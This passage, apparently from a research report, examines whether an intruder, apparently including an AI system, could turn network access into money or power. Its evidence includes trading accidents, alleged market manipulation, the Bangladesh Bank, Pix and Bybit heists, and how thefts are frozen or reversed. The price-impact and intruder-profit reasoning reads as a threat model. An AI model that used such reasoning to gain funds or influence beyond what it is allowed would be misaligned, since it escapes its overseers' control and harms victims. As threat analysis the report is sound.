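Acts in the first three rows mostly change what a person officially owns or is allowed to do. A government can apply them to millions of people in a day and can often reverse them almost as fast. Repaying money later does not make up for meals a family has already missed.

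Police may act on an incorrect record. In 2004, police in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring because a neighbouring county's computer showed a warrant for him. Within about 15 minutes, a clerk found that the county had withdrawn the warrant months earlier, but officers had already handcuffed and searched him. The US Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun the officers found. A forged entry could cause an arrest in the same way, although the person arrested can protest and a clerk can check the record.

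Governments can also pressure people to obey by imposing penalties through databases. Under a 2023 law, Russia can serve a call-up notice by placing it in an online register. A man who ignores it can lose the right to leave the country, drive, borrow money or register property. Software can impose all of these penalties except the travel ban, which needs a guard at the border. The penalties make life harder for a man who hides, but the army still has to get him to a barracks and make him fight.

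Orders to use force are the hardest to carry out through a network, because soldiers may refuse even a genuine one. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. He controlled the communications and had loyal ministers. Legislators climbed the Assembly's fences and voted within hours to end martial law. Some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag the legislators out. Yoon had withdrawn the decree by morning.

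## Market data and trading accidents

An exchange's computers match any valid order to buy or sell within a fraction of a second, and nobody has to approve it. Someone at a keyboard can commit billions of dollars this way, so financial markets look like the easiest place to turn network access into wealth.

### Electronic trading and algorithmic trading

Trading is electronic when the two sides deal through a computer system, even if a person typed every order. It is algorithmic when software decides something about the order, such as its timing or price. Figures that circulate online often confuse the two or give no source.

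The largest market is foreign exchange, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, surveys every three years. According to *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025), trading averaged $9.6 trillion a day that month, up 28 percent from 2022. The month was unusually busy because new American tariffs had unsettled markets. About $1.2 trillion of the daily total came from trades dealers made to shift risk between their own desks or consolidate existing contracts. Authorities in 52 jurisdictions collected the data from more than 1,100 banks and other dealers.

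Electronic trading accounted for 59 percent of foreign exchange trading, almost the same share as in 2022, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). Traders still use voice for some large orders because this can move the price less. The 59 percent includes trades that a company treasurer makes by clicking on a quote as well as trades that a program makes by itself, so the share traded by algorithms is smaller.

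The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, found that 75 to 80 percent of European share trading between 2022 and 2025 took place on order books, where a computer typically matches buyers with sellers (ESMA, 2026). To estimate how much trading was algorithmic, ESMA (2021) collected quarterly totals for 2018 and 2019 from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. High-frequency trading, a kind of algorithmic trading that uses very fast connections and sends many messages, made up about 60 percent of the volume in shares. In derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, about 70 percent of trading was still not algorithmic at the end of 2019.

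EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly. A pension fund manager who decides to buy a share and lets a program choose the timing is trading algorithmically. Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market can also depend heavily on the definition used. ESMA's *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014) used data on 100 shares from nine countries in May 2013. High-frequency trading made up 24 percent of the value traded under a definition that covered mainly specialist firms, and 43 percent under a looser one that included investment banks' fast trading, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*.

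By the end of February 2025, algorithms accounted for about 54 percent of share trading by value in India, according to National Stock Exchange data in Business Standard's *Trading with machine*. Brokers there have to tag algorithmic orders, so the exchange can count them directly.

The programs that place a high share of trades belong to competing firms, so an intruder who took over one firm's software would control only that firm's orders.

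### Capital and counterparties

An intruder who takes control of a broker's order system can place trades, but whatever she buys belongs to the broker or its customers.

The broker's capital limits how much she can buy. Traders can take positions larger than their cash by posting margin, a deposit against losses. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, gives the example of a 100-rupee share in an order reproduced in National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). A trader needs 100 rupees to buy the share. A futures contract, which commits him to a later trade at a price agreed now, gives him the same exposure for perhaps 20 rupees. An option gives him the right, but not the duty, to trade at a set price, and options that expire the next day may give him similar exposure for only 1 rupee.

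Leverage lets an intruder take larger positions with the same money, but the clearing house, which guarantees trades between its members, can demand more margin during the day. Brokers in the United States and the EU must also check orders before sending them and block any that exceed limits on size, price or credit. ESMA issued new guidance on these checks in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). An intruder with deep access to a broker's systems might be able to raise the broker's limits, but not those set by the exchange or the clearing house.

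If the intruder makes the broker overpay, the money goes to the seller, so she needs an account of her own to sell from. Thieves in Japan used this method in 2025. They bought obscure shares, hijacked customers' brokerage accounts to bid up the price, and then sold their own shares. Japan's Financial Services Agency counted more than ¥500 billion of unauthorised sales and purchases in the first half of the year. The thieves' profit was smaller, because that total includes everything they traded through the hijacked accounts.

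Even a completed trade may not last. Exchanges can cancel trades, as the London Metal Exchange did with a day's nickel trading in 2022.

### The square-root rule of price impact

Buying tends to push a price up, and selling tends to push it down. The average change is called price impact. Large traders usually split an order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole a metaorder. Its impact roughly follows a square-root rule:

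I = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here I is the average relative change in price between the first and last trade. Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, and V is the number the whole market trades in a day. σ is the share's daily volatility, the size of its typical daily price move, and Y is a constant close to 1. An order four times as large has twice the impact.

Much evidence supports the rule. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) finds that it holds approximately across markets and trading strategies, and cites a sample of 700,000 American orders. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo exchange, reports that earlier estimates of the exponent cluster around 0.5, the exponent of a square root. Both papers give exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 for Madrid and London, but they differ on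 which figure belongs to which city.

Suppose a share costs $50, 10 million shares trade each day, and daily volatility is 2 percent. A buyer takes 2.5 million shares, a quarter of the day's volume. With Y equal to 1:

I = 2% × √0.25 = 1%

The price ends at $50.50. Because the impact grows with the square root of the amount bought so far, the average price paid is two-thirds of the way up, at about $50.33. The buyer has spent $125.8 million and has a paper profit of about $417,000. To collect this profit he must sell, which pushes the price down by about 50 cents.

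| Price when he starts selling | Average sale price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50.50, if the whole rise has lasted | $50.17 | Loses about $0.4 million |
| $50.33, if a third of it has faded | $50.00 | Loses about $0.8 million |
| $50.00, if all of it has faded | $49.67 | Loses about $1.7 million |

Waiting does not help unless the share price rises for some other reason. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, finds that the impact of each small order fades with time.

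The rule describes averages for orders that traders spread out with some care. Someone who tried to buy a quarter of a day's volume in five minutes would probably pay much more. Even under the rule, a trader could profit from moving a price by holding other contracts that gain when it moves.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that autumn. They found that a fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

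Buyers were scarce, and high-frequency firms began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' and funds' values moments earlier, some for a penny. The exchanges cancelled these trades.

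The Bank of England thought that pauses in futures trading might have amplified a sudden fall in sterling in October 2016, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithmic trading has improved markets in normal conditions but that some kinds may worsen periods of stress.

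Navinder Sarao traded that day from his parents' house in west London, with little more than an internet connection and a brokerage account. He placed large orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders, a practice known as spoofing. American regulators alleged that he had contributed to the crash, though economists dispute how much. By the regulators' count, he made about $880,000 that day, a tiny sum compared with the fall in share values. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million from several years of trading.

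### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was running new order-routing software on only seven of its eight servers because a technician had missed the eighth. Old code on that server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, the code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, according to the SEC's 2013 settlement with the firm.

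Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, those with the most extreme prices. Within days Knight had to give investors most of the company in return for $400 million.

*Equity trading in the 21st century*, a paper Knight commissioned before the accident, warned about poorly capitalised brokers that gave electronic traders market access without enough real-time risk controls. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking such controls.

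For those 45 minutes the faulty software had as much freedom as an intruder could want, because it traded with genuine credentials and no limit stopped it. It lost Knight's capital to unrelated traders who happened to be on the other side. An attacker who caused the same fault on purpose could have ruined the firm. He might also have profited by betting against Knight's shares, which lost about three-quarters of their value in two days, but a large bet placed just beforehand would have drawn investigators' attention.

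### A false tweet and a hijacked terminal

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in market value within about three minutes, then regained it within a few more minutes, after AP and the White House denied the story. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

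The hackers caused the selling by giving false information to people and programs, without touching any trading system. The $136 billion was a change in the total value of the shares in the index, only a very small fraction of which were traded. To profit, the hackers would have had to place bets beforehand and close them within minutes, and nobody has shown that they did.

According to Group-IB, a security company that investigated the attack, intruders used malware to take over the trading terminal of Energobank, a regional bank in the Russian city of Kazan, for 14 minutes on 27 February 2015. They placed orders for several hundred million dollars, and the exchange rate swung between about 55 and 66 roubles to the dollar.

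Energobank put its loss at 244 million roubles, about $4 million at the time. Most of that money went to traders who already had orders waiting on the exchange. Group-IB found no sign that the intruders had profited and thought they might have been rehearsing. The Moscow Exchange said nobody had hacked its systems, and Russia's central bank considered traders' mistakes a possible explanation. If Group-IB is right, the intruders briefly moved a large country's exchange rate using one small bank's credentials.

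### Jane Street in India

Jane Street, an American trading firm, holds ordinary trading accounts, so it would not need to break into anyone's systems to profit from moving a price. In July 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, accused it of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades* reports that SEBI had begun looking at the firm after Jane Street sued a rival for hiring away traders who ran a secret and highly profitable Indian options strategy.

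SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty options expired. Between 9:15 and 11:47 that morning, Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees ($525 million) of bank shares and futures on them. It accounted for 15 to 25 percent of the value traded in nearly all of these shares. Meanwhile it built an options position, equivalent to about 321 billion rupees of shares, that would gain if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold almost everything it had bought in the morning. It lost money on those trades but made 7.35 billion rupees ($88 million) that day, because its options position was so much larger.

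The scheme SEBI alleges would work because the market in Bank Nifty options was much larger than the linked market in the underlying shares. Options trading that day was equivalent to 353 times the value traded in the shares. Losses from price impact would be the cost of moving a price on which a much larger bet depended.

Jane Street denies manipulation and describes its trades as conventional index arbitrage, buying the cheaper of two linked assets and selling the more expensive one. Its lawyers argue that bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. The firm's appeal cites two late-2024 reviews, one by the exchange and one by a SEBI department, that reportedly found no proof of manipulation, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on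 21 October*.

Some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. To measure how much Jane Street pushed up the price of ICICI Bank shares, SEBI added up the differences between the price of each of the firm's purchases and the price of the trade before it. The total was 1,653 rupees, for a share that cost about 994 rupees. Everyone else's trades added up to minus 1,659 rupees, and the price ended the morning 6.45 rupees lower. A buyer who keeps accepting sellers' asking prices will score highly on this measure even if the price falls back after every purchase. SEBI also chose most of the days it studied closely from the firm's 30 most profitable days.

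The sizes of the positions are harder for Jane Street to explain, because arbitrage normally pairs positions of roughly equal size, and the options position was 7.3 times as large as the morning's purchases.

SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets on 3 July 2025 and lifted the bar on 18 July, after the firm had deposited 48.4 billion rupees (about $564 million) in escrow. SEBI had calculated that the firm gained this amount unlawfully. It was about 13 percent of the 365 billion rupees that Jane Street made in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The firm reportedly had no plans to return to equity options there (Outlook Business, *Jane Street complies with Sebi directive, deposits $564 million in escrow*).

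No tribunal has yet ruled on whether the firm manipulated the market. The firm has appealed for access to more of SEBI's records, and on 21 October 2026 the Securities Appellate Tribunal reserved its decision on that request, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). In September 2026 SEBI brought a similar case against two related Indian entities, accusing them of distorting the prices of smaller, less traded shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

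### How much skilled trading can earn

Legal trading avoids many of the problems a thief faces, because the trader owns the account, nobody tries to reverse an honest profit, and he can spend it openly. Jane Street had about $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024. It had more than 2,600 employees, according to SEBI, but much of a trading firm's work needs only computers, data and a network connection.

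Price impact still limits how much a good forecast is worth. Suppose a trader knows that a share will rise by a fraction e that other people do not expect. He should keep buying until his own impact has raised the price by e. If he can later sell at the predicted price without pushing it down, the square-root rule with Y equal to 1 gives:

best order, as a share of daily volume = (e ÷ σ)²

profit = value of daily volume × e³ ÷ (3 × σ²)

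In the earlier example, $500 million of the share traded each day. A trader who foresaw a rise of 0.2 percent should buy $5 million of it and would earn about $3,300. A trader who foresaw a rise of 0.4 percent should buy $20 million and would earn about $27,000, eight times as much. Earnings therefore grow much faster than the forecasting advantage, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that human traders are a poor guide to what a machine could earn. But dealers who keep losing to one customer quote that customer worse prices, and rivals look for whatever that customer has found.

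Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, the most successful known case, reached a limit on its size. It earned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and more than $100 billion in total, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. At that rate, $1 million would grow to about $4 trillion in 30 years. But Renaissance held the fund at around $10 billion in its later years and paid out the profits, because larger trades would have moved prices against it.

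Traders have occasionally forced a major state to change policy. In September 1992 they sold so much sterling that Britain had to leave the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, under which it had promised to keep its currency within a fixed range. George Soros's fund bet about $10 billion and made about $1 billion. In a single day, the government spent billions from its reserves, raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15 percent before giving up.

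Soros could not have done this alone. Many investors already thought sterling was overvalued, and the government was an unusual target because it had promised to buy sterling at a price it could not sustain. Most large currencies now float, so their governments make no such promise. A government that fixes its exchange rate can restrict who may trade the currency, as Malaysia did in 1998 when it shut down trading of the ringgit abroad.

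## Records of bank and cryptocurrency thefts

Thefts are a better test than honest trading of whether money can be kept, because the victims will notice that it is gone. Each theft involves four sums that are useful to separate: the amount the thieves tried to take, the amount they moved out of the victim's account, the amount they converted and the amount they kept. Headlines usually give only one of the first two.

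### Bangladesh Bank, February 2016

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, holds dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In early 2016 intruders used malware to capture its employees' SWIFT passwords. *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* (Kabir, 2023) reports that the bank's SWIFT computers were on the open internet, with no firewall and nobody monitoring them. On the evening of Thursday 4 February, the intruders sent the New York Fed 35 instructions to pay out a total of $951 million.

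*The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the New York Fed first rejected all 35 of the thieves' requests to transfer money from Bangladesh's central bank because they lacked the names of correspondent banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent the requests again the same day. The New York Fed then paid five, worth $101 million, and held the other 30 for a sanctions review. Reuters later reported that "Jupiter", a word in the address of a bank branch in Manila, was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. The review saved Bangladesh about $850 million largely by luck.

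The payments that went through also looked odd. A source close to Bangladesh Bank said four of them went to individuals, which was rare for a central bank, and that the same names appeared on some of the blocked instructions. Staff in New York asked Bangladesh Bank what the payments were for, but the weekend had begun in Dhaka. By the time Bangladesh Bank found the problem and wrote back, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a bank holiday in the Philippines.

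One of the five payments was for $20 million to a nonexistent foundation in Sri Lanka. The thieves had misspelled "foundation", and the receiving bank thought the sum was too large for Sri Lanka. It asked Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment. Deutsche Bank stopped the transfer, and Bangladesh got the money back.

The other $81 million reached four accounts at the Jupiter Street branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Makati, in greater Manila. The accounts had been opened months earlier with false information. To move the money further, the thieves needed people in the Philippines. Philrem, a remittance company, changed the money into pesos, which went to three casinos, according to *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025), a report by the news site bdnews24. Philippine money laundering law did not yet cover casinos, and once gamblers had exchanged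 the cash for chips and back, investigators could find little trace of it.

Bangladesh Bank accuses RCBC of joining the theft, and the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023) summarises its claims. RCBC allegedly placed a hold on the accounts on Friday evening, but senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. According to the complaint, someone logged RCBC out of SWIFT on Sunday, so it did not receive the requests to stop the payments until Tuesday morning. Staff then allegedly emptied most of the accounts before managers imposed another hold that afternoon. The complaint describes an employee who overrode the bank's cash limit to hand over a cardboard box full of money while the security cameras were off. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and RCBC denies that it took part in a conspiracy.

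| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| SWIFT's authentication | Accepted the messages, because the thieves had real credentials |
| Format check in New York | Rejected all 35 instructions, then passed the corrected versions |
| Sanctions review in New York | Held 30 payments worth about $850 million |
| Questions from New York to Dhaka | Got no answer over the weekend |
| Banks handling the Sri Lankan payment | Noticed its size and a spelling mistake, and saved $20 million |
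| RCBC's checks on new customers | Let people open accounts with false information |
| RCBC's first hold on the accounts | Allegedly lasted about 45 minutes |
| Casinos' checks | Had no basis in money-laundering law at the time |

Reports differ on how much of the $81 million Bangladesh recovered. Kabir puts it at about $18 million, while a Bangla report by bdnews24 (2026) says Bangladesh recovered $15 million from the owner of one casino and $66.4 million is still missing. The thieves and their helpers therefore kept between $63 million and $66 million, about two-thirds of what left New York and 7 percent of what they tried to steal. American prosecutors attribute the theft to North Korea, but nobody outside the group behind it knows how much North Korea received after the helpers took their share.

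### Ten years in court

A Philippine court convicted the manager of the RCBC branch on eight counts of money laundering in 2019. It sentenced her to four to seven years on each count and fined her $109 million, according to *Ex-bank manager guilty of money laundering* (2019). The Court of Appeals has since upheld the conviction, as *CA affirms conviction of ex-RCBC exec in $81-M Bangladesh bank heist* reports. bdnews24 puts the Philippine central bank's fine against RCBC at $19.1 million.

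Bangladesh Bank's 2020 lawsuit in New York has moved slowly. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed several claims, along with the case against four RCBC defendants, according to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB’s lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*. Bloomberry, which operates one of the casinos, got out of the case because the New York courts had no jurisdiction over it, GGRAsia reports. The New York Supreme Court was still ruling in April 2026 on which documents RCBC could keep from the public, according to its order in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*.

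In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of the full $81 million from RCBC. The Bangladeshi police admitted that they did not yet have the money, because they need the Philippine authorities' cooperation to collect it. In June 2026 they sent the attorney general a draft charge sheet of nearly 10,000 pages. It names 64 people and institutions, including a former governor of Bangladesh Bank and eight current or former officials of the bank (The Financial Express, *CID submits draft chargesheet naming 64 individuals, entities*, 2026). One of the eight first reported the theft to the police. On 25 November 2026 the police missed the deadline for their final report for the hundredth time.

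RCBC may eventually have to repay Bangladesh, since it is a large bank with assets that courts can reach. That payment would take nothing from the thieves. The amount a victim recovers should therefore be recorded separately from the amount a thief keeps, because a court that cannot find the thief can change only the amount recovered.

### Other banks

Thieves have used the same approach elsewhere with mixed results. In 2015 thieves obtained the SWIFT credentials of Banco del Austro in Ecuador and got Wells Fargo to send about $12 million to accounts abroad. In 2017 others sent about $60 million out of Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, and the bank said it had recovered all but about $500,000. Police in Sri Lanka arrested men who had gone to a bank branch to withdraw some of the stolen money.

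The Carbanak group, which Kabir also lists, stole from banks in Russia, Ukraine and the United States between 2013 and 2015. Among other methods, it made cash machines dispense notes at set times while accomplices waited to collect them. The group could thus steal money and turn it into cash in one step, but it could take only as much as the machines held and the accomplices could carry.

In 2025, thieves stole from Brazilian banks through the technology companies that connect smaller institutions to Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. In the early hours of 30 June, they used one of these companies, C&M Software, to send money out of accounts that at least six institutions held at the central bank to settle payments. One institution, BMP, lost 541 million reais (about $100 million).

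São Paulo police arrested a C&M employee and said he had admitted selling his login for 5,000 reais and helping the thieves for another 10,000. The two payments total about $2,800, and BMP alone lost 36,000 times as much. Traffickers have paid far more for the code to a single container, so the price of an insider's help can have little to do with its value to the buyer.

Pix settles payments within seconds at any hour, so the thieves did not have to time the theft for a long weekend. They moved the money through receiving accounts, and a court froze 270 million reais in one of them. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT estimated that they had converted $30 million to $40 million into cryptocurrency. The total they kept is not public.

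Two months later, thieves sent about 710 million reais ($130 million) through another provider, Sinqia, mostly from HSBC's Brazilian business. Sinqia's parent company told American regulators that the intruders had used a supplier's stolen credentials. According to Brazilian press reports, the central bank blocked 589 million reais, or 83 percent. It then limited single transfers to 15,000 reais for institutions that connect through such providers. At that limit, moving 710 million reais would take more than 47,000 transfers, which would be much easier to notice.

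### Bybit, February 2025

Balances in a cryptocurrency such as ether are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. Anyone with the right secret key can move a balance without the account holder's consent or a payment clerk's approval, and no correspondent bank can refuse the payment.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its customers' ether in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. Several employees had to approve any transfer out of it. On 21 February 2025 they approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. About $1.5 billion of ether went to the thieves instead, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

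*North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) puts the loss from the Bybit theft at $1.46 billion. The thieves did not break into Bybit itself but tampered with software from another company, Safe{Wallet}, that Bybit used to collect approvals for transfers. Earlier in the month of the theft, they deceived a Safe{Wallet} developer and, through his computer, changed the software so that Bybit's employees would see one destination and approve another. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within days.

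Several people approved the transfer at Bybit, as its procedure required, but they could not tell what they were approving because they all relied on the same altered display. Additional approvers using that display would not have helped. The Wilson Center suggests that checking the destination outside the display, or delaying large withdrawals, could have prevented the loss.

Bybit survived the largest theft on record. Within about three days it had borrowed and bought enough ether to replace what it had lost, and it continued to process customer withdrawals.

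### Traceable, frozen, unrecovered and spendable

By 20 March 2025 the thieves had changed 86 percent of the stolen ether into bitcoin, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. This report counts stolen cryptocurrency as converted only once someone has accepted it in exchange for dollars or goods, so changing ether into bitcoin does not count.

| Word | Meaning | Bybit case | Who reports it |
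|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Analysts can see which addresses hold the coins | About 69 percent in April 2025 | Zhou |
| Frozen | A company or court is preventing anyone from moving them | About $30.5 million in August 2026 | Bybit |
| Unrecovered | The victim does not have them back | About $1.41 billion in August 2026 | Nobody directly; the loss minus the amount Bybit says it recovered |
| Spendable | The thieves can buy things with them | Unknown | Nobody outside North Korea |

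Analysts may be able to trace stolen bitcoin from one address to another without being able to stop the thief from moving it. Tracing also gets harder with time. Zhou said in March that 89 percent of the stolen money was traceable, but a month later the figure was 69 percent. The thieves used mixers, services that pool many people's coins so that observers can't easily tell whose went where. They also made thousands of small transfers, which the Wilson Center thinks were meant to overwhelm the people tracking them.

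A company can freeze stolen coins only while it controls them, and it must be willing to act. The chance usually comes when the thief exchanges one currency for another or cashes out, and it may last only minutes. The issuers of some cryptocurrencies can also block a balance. A network's users can in principle agree to rewrite its ledger, but nobody reversed the Bybit theft that way.

In an August press release, Bybit (2026) reports that it has recovered $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians have frozen about $30.5 million, which neither Bybit nor the thieves can use until someone decides who owns it. The company has also sued North Korea in Washington, and the court has forbidden the unidentified holders of certain stolen coins to move them. The North Korean government will not obey such an order, though exchanges that do business in America probably will.

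The recovered and frozen sums together come to 5.4 percent of $1.46 billion:

($48.4 million + $30.5 million) ÷ $1,460 million = 5.4 percent

The percentage is approximate, partly because cryptocurrency prices move and Bybit does not say when it valued the coins. Bybit also has an interest in showing progress, but even by its own figures, about $1.38 billion has not been recovered or frozen.

It is much less certain how much of this money North Korea can spend. The Wilson Center expects the government to receive far less than it stole because laundering is expensive. The thieves appear to rely on criminal groups in China and Southeast Asia, which charge for the service. Some of the coins may be sitting in wallets until it is safer to sell them, in which case North Korea can't use them yet, even though they haven't been recovered.

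In one of the two largest thefts, from Bangladesh's central bank, controls at banks prevented most of the attempted theft, and a casino owner later returned part of the rest. In the other, at Bybit, no bank could block the transfers, so the thieves took almost everything they attempted to take and have kept control of most of it. Cryptocurrency is easier to keep for someone who has only a network connection, since holding coins requires no building, identity papers or cooperative banker, but selling a billion dollars' worth still requires many buyers.

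### North Korea's proceeds

Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, estimates that thieves took more than $3.4 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025. About 59 percent of it went to North Korea, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). North Korea took at least $2.02 billion, 51 percent more than the year before, bringing its estimated total over the years to $6.75 billion, according to *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (Payment Expert, 2025). The latest figures cover the first half of 2026 and are in *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* by TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis.

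| Period | Total stolen | North Korea | Share | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.2 billion | $1.34 billion | 61 percent | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | over $3.4 billion | $2.02 billion | 59 percent | Chainalysis |
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 74 percent | TRM Labs |
| First half of 2026 | $972 million | $643 million | 66 percent | TRM Labs |

These totals depend heavily on a few very large thefts. Without the Bybit theft, North Korea's 2025 figure would have been about $560 million, less than half that of 2024. In the first half of 2026 the number of hacks rose from 83 to 207, the most TRM Labs has recorded in any six months, while the sum stolen fell by more than half. The median hack took $219,000, but two thefts in April, from the trading platform Drift and from KelpDAO, together took $577 million.

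Most hacks exploited coding errors in automated financial programs, but about 76 percent of the losses came from the roughly 15 percent of incidents in which thieves compromised the keys, credentials or approval systems that control the money. The Bybit theft was one of these, and the Bangladesh Bank theft was similar because the thieves also took over the means of approving payments.

The $2.02 billion stolen in 2025 equals about 6 percent of North Korea's annual national income, which South Korea's central bank estimates at a little over $30 billion. It is also more than five times the value of the goods that North Korea officially exported in 2024, which was about $360 million. The Wilson Center reports that an American official estimated in 2024 that cybercrime brought in about half of the country's foreign-currency earnings. Some UN member states believe that it largely pays for the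 weapons programme. These comparisons use the amount stolen or outside estimates of earnings because the amount that reached the government is unknown.

The $2.02 billion that North Korea's hackers stole in their best year is about half of what a mid-sized bank might hold in cash and central bank deposits. A bank with $50 billion in assets that keeps 8 percent of them in this form would hold $4 billion. Bangladesh, a fairly poor country, had reserves of $30.06 billion in February 2026, according to The Daily Star (2026).

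North Korea is probably the best example of digital theft adding to a state's power, but it already had weapons scientists, factories and an army to protect them before the thefts began. Its government also will not extradite its hackers. It lacked money because sanctions had cut off most legal ways of earning it. A group without a country could hold as much stolen cryptocurrency, but it would have to buy laboratories and hire staff in places where police could arrest them.

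### Thefts that nobody counts

Published cases are a poor sample of all attempts, because a bank that stops a forged payment has little reason to announce it, while a large loss is hard to hide from auditors, customers and courts. Suppose thieves make 100 attempts and 10 succeed. If 8 of the successes and 9 of the failures become public, a reader of those 17 cases will conclude that thieves succeed almost half the time, although the true rate is 10 percent.

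The omissions can also make thieves look less capable than they are. A thief who took small sums from many companies, or disguised the transfers as ordinary invoice payments, might never be noticed and so never appear in the records. A theft as large as the one in Bangladesh is much less likely to go unnoticed, because when $81 million leaves an account, the bank's ledger stops matching its correspondent's and somebody eventually has to explain why. Banks may still settle smaller losses privately.

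Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to see than bank thefts because the ledger is public, but the ledger does not show who the thief is. Chainalysis first estimated that North Korea had stolen about $1 billion in 2023 and later cut this to $660.5 million. Its totals can also rise as it identifies more addresses. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, it expected this to push its 2024 figure for all illicit cryptocurrency activity, which covers much more than theft, above the previous year's. TRM Labs leaves out phishing, scams and the wages of North Koreans who get remote computing jobs under false identities. Those wages are hard to classify as theft because many of the workers do the job they are paid for.

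## Legal and technical records of reversed transactions

A victim who notices a theft still needs someone with the power to undo it. The receiving bank or a court may be able to reverse a bank transfer. An exchange can cancel trades, some companies can freeze the digital tokens they issue, and the users of a blockchain can agree to change its ledger. Each power is governed by different rules, so a thief who is safe from one may still be exposed to another.

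### Citibank's mistaken payment

Settlement finality exists because a bank that receives a payment may use the money to pay another bank. If the first bank could cancel its payment hours later, the third bank's balance would also be in doubt. In some European countries, a bankruptcy order used to take effect from the previous midnight and could undo payments the failed bank had made earlier that day. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended this for the payment systems it covers. It also bars banks from revoking a payment order after a point that each system's rules must define.

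In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank cancel a transfer order until the receiving bank accepts it. After that, cancellation normally requires the receiving bank's agreement, so a recall message from a robbed bank is mostly a request.

The recipient of a final payment may still have to give it back. *In re* (Park, 2022), a judge's concurring opinion in a case about Citibank, gives the general rule that people who receive money by mistake must return it. Rather than cancelling the first payment, a court enforces the rule by ordering a second one in the opposite direction.

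In August 2020 Citibank meant to send lenders $7.8 million in interest on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It instead sent more than $900 million of its own money, enough to repay all the outstanding principal, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022). Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it. Fund managers acting for the other lenders refused to return the rest, more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022).

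The managers relied on the discharge-for-value defence, which lets a creditor keep money paid to him by mistake if he was owed it and had no notice of the mistake. A creditor had kept nearly $2 million this way in an earlier New York case, Banque Worms. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* points out that the loan in that case fell due on the day of the payment, and that the bank reported its error nearly two hours after the payment.

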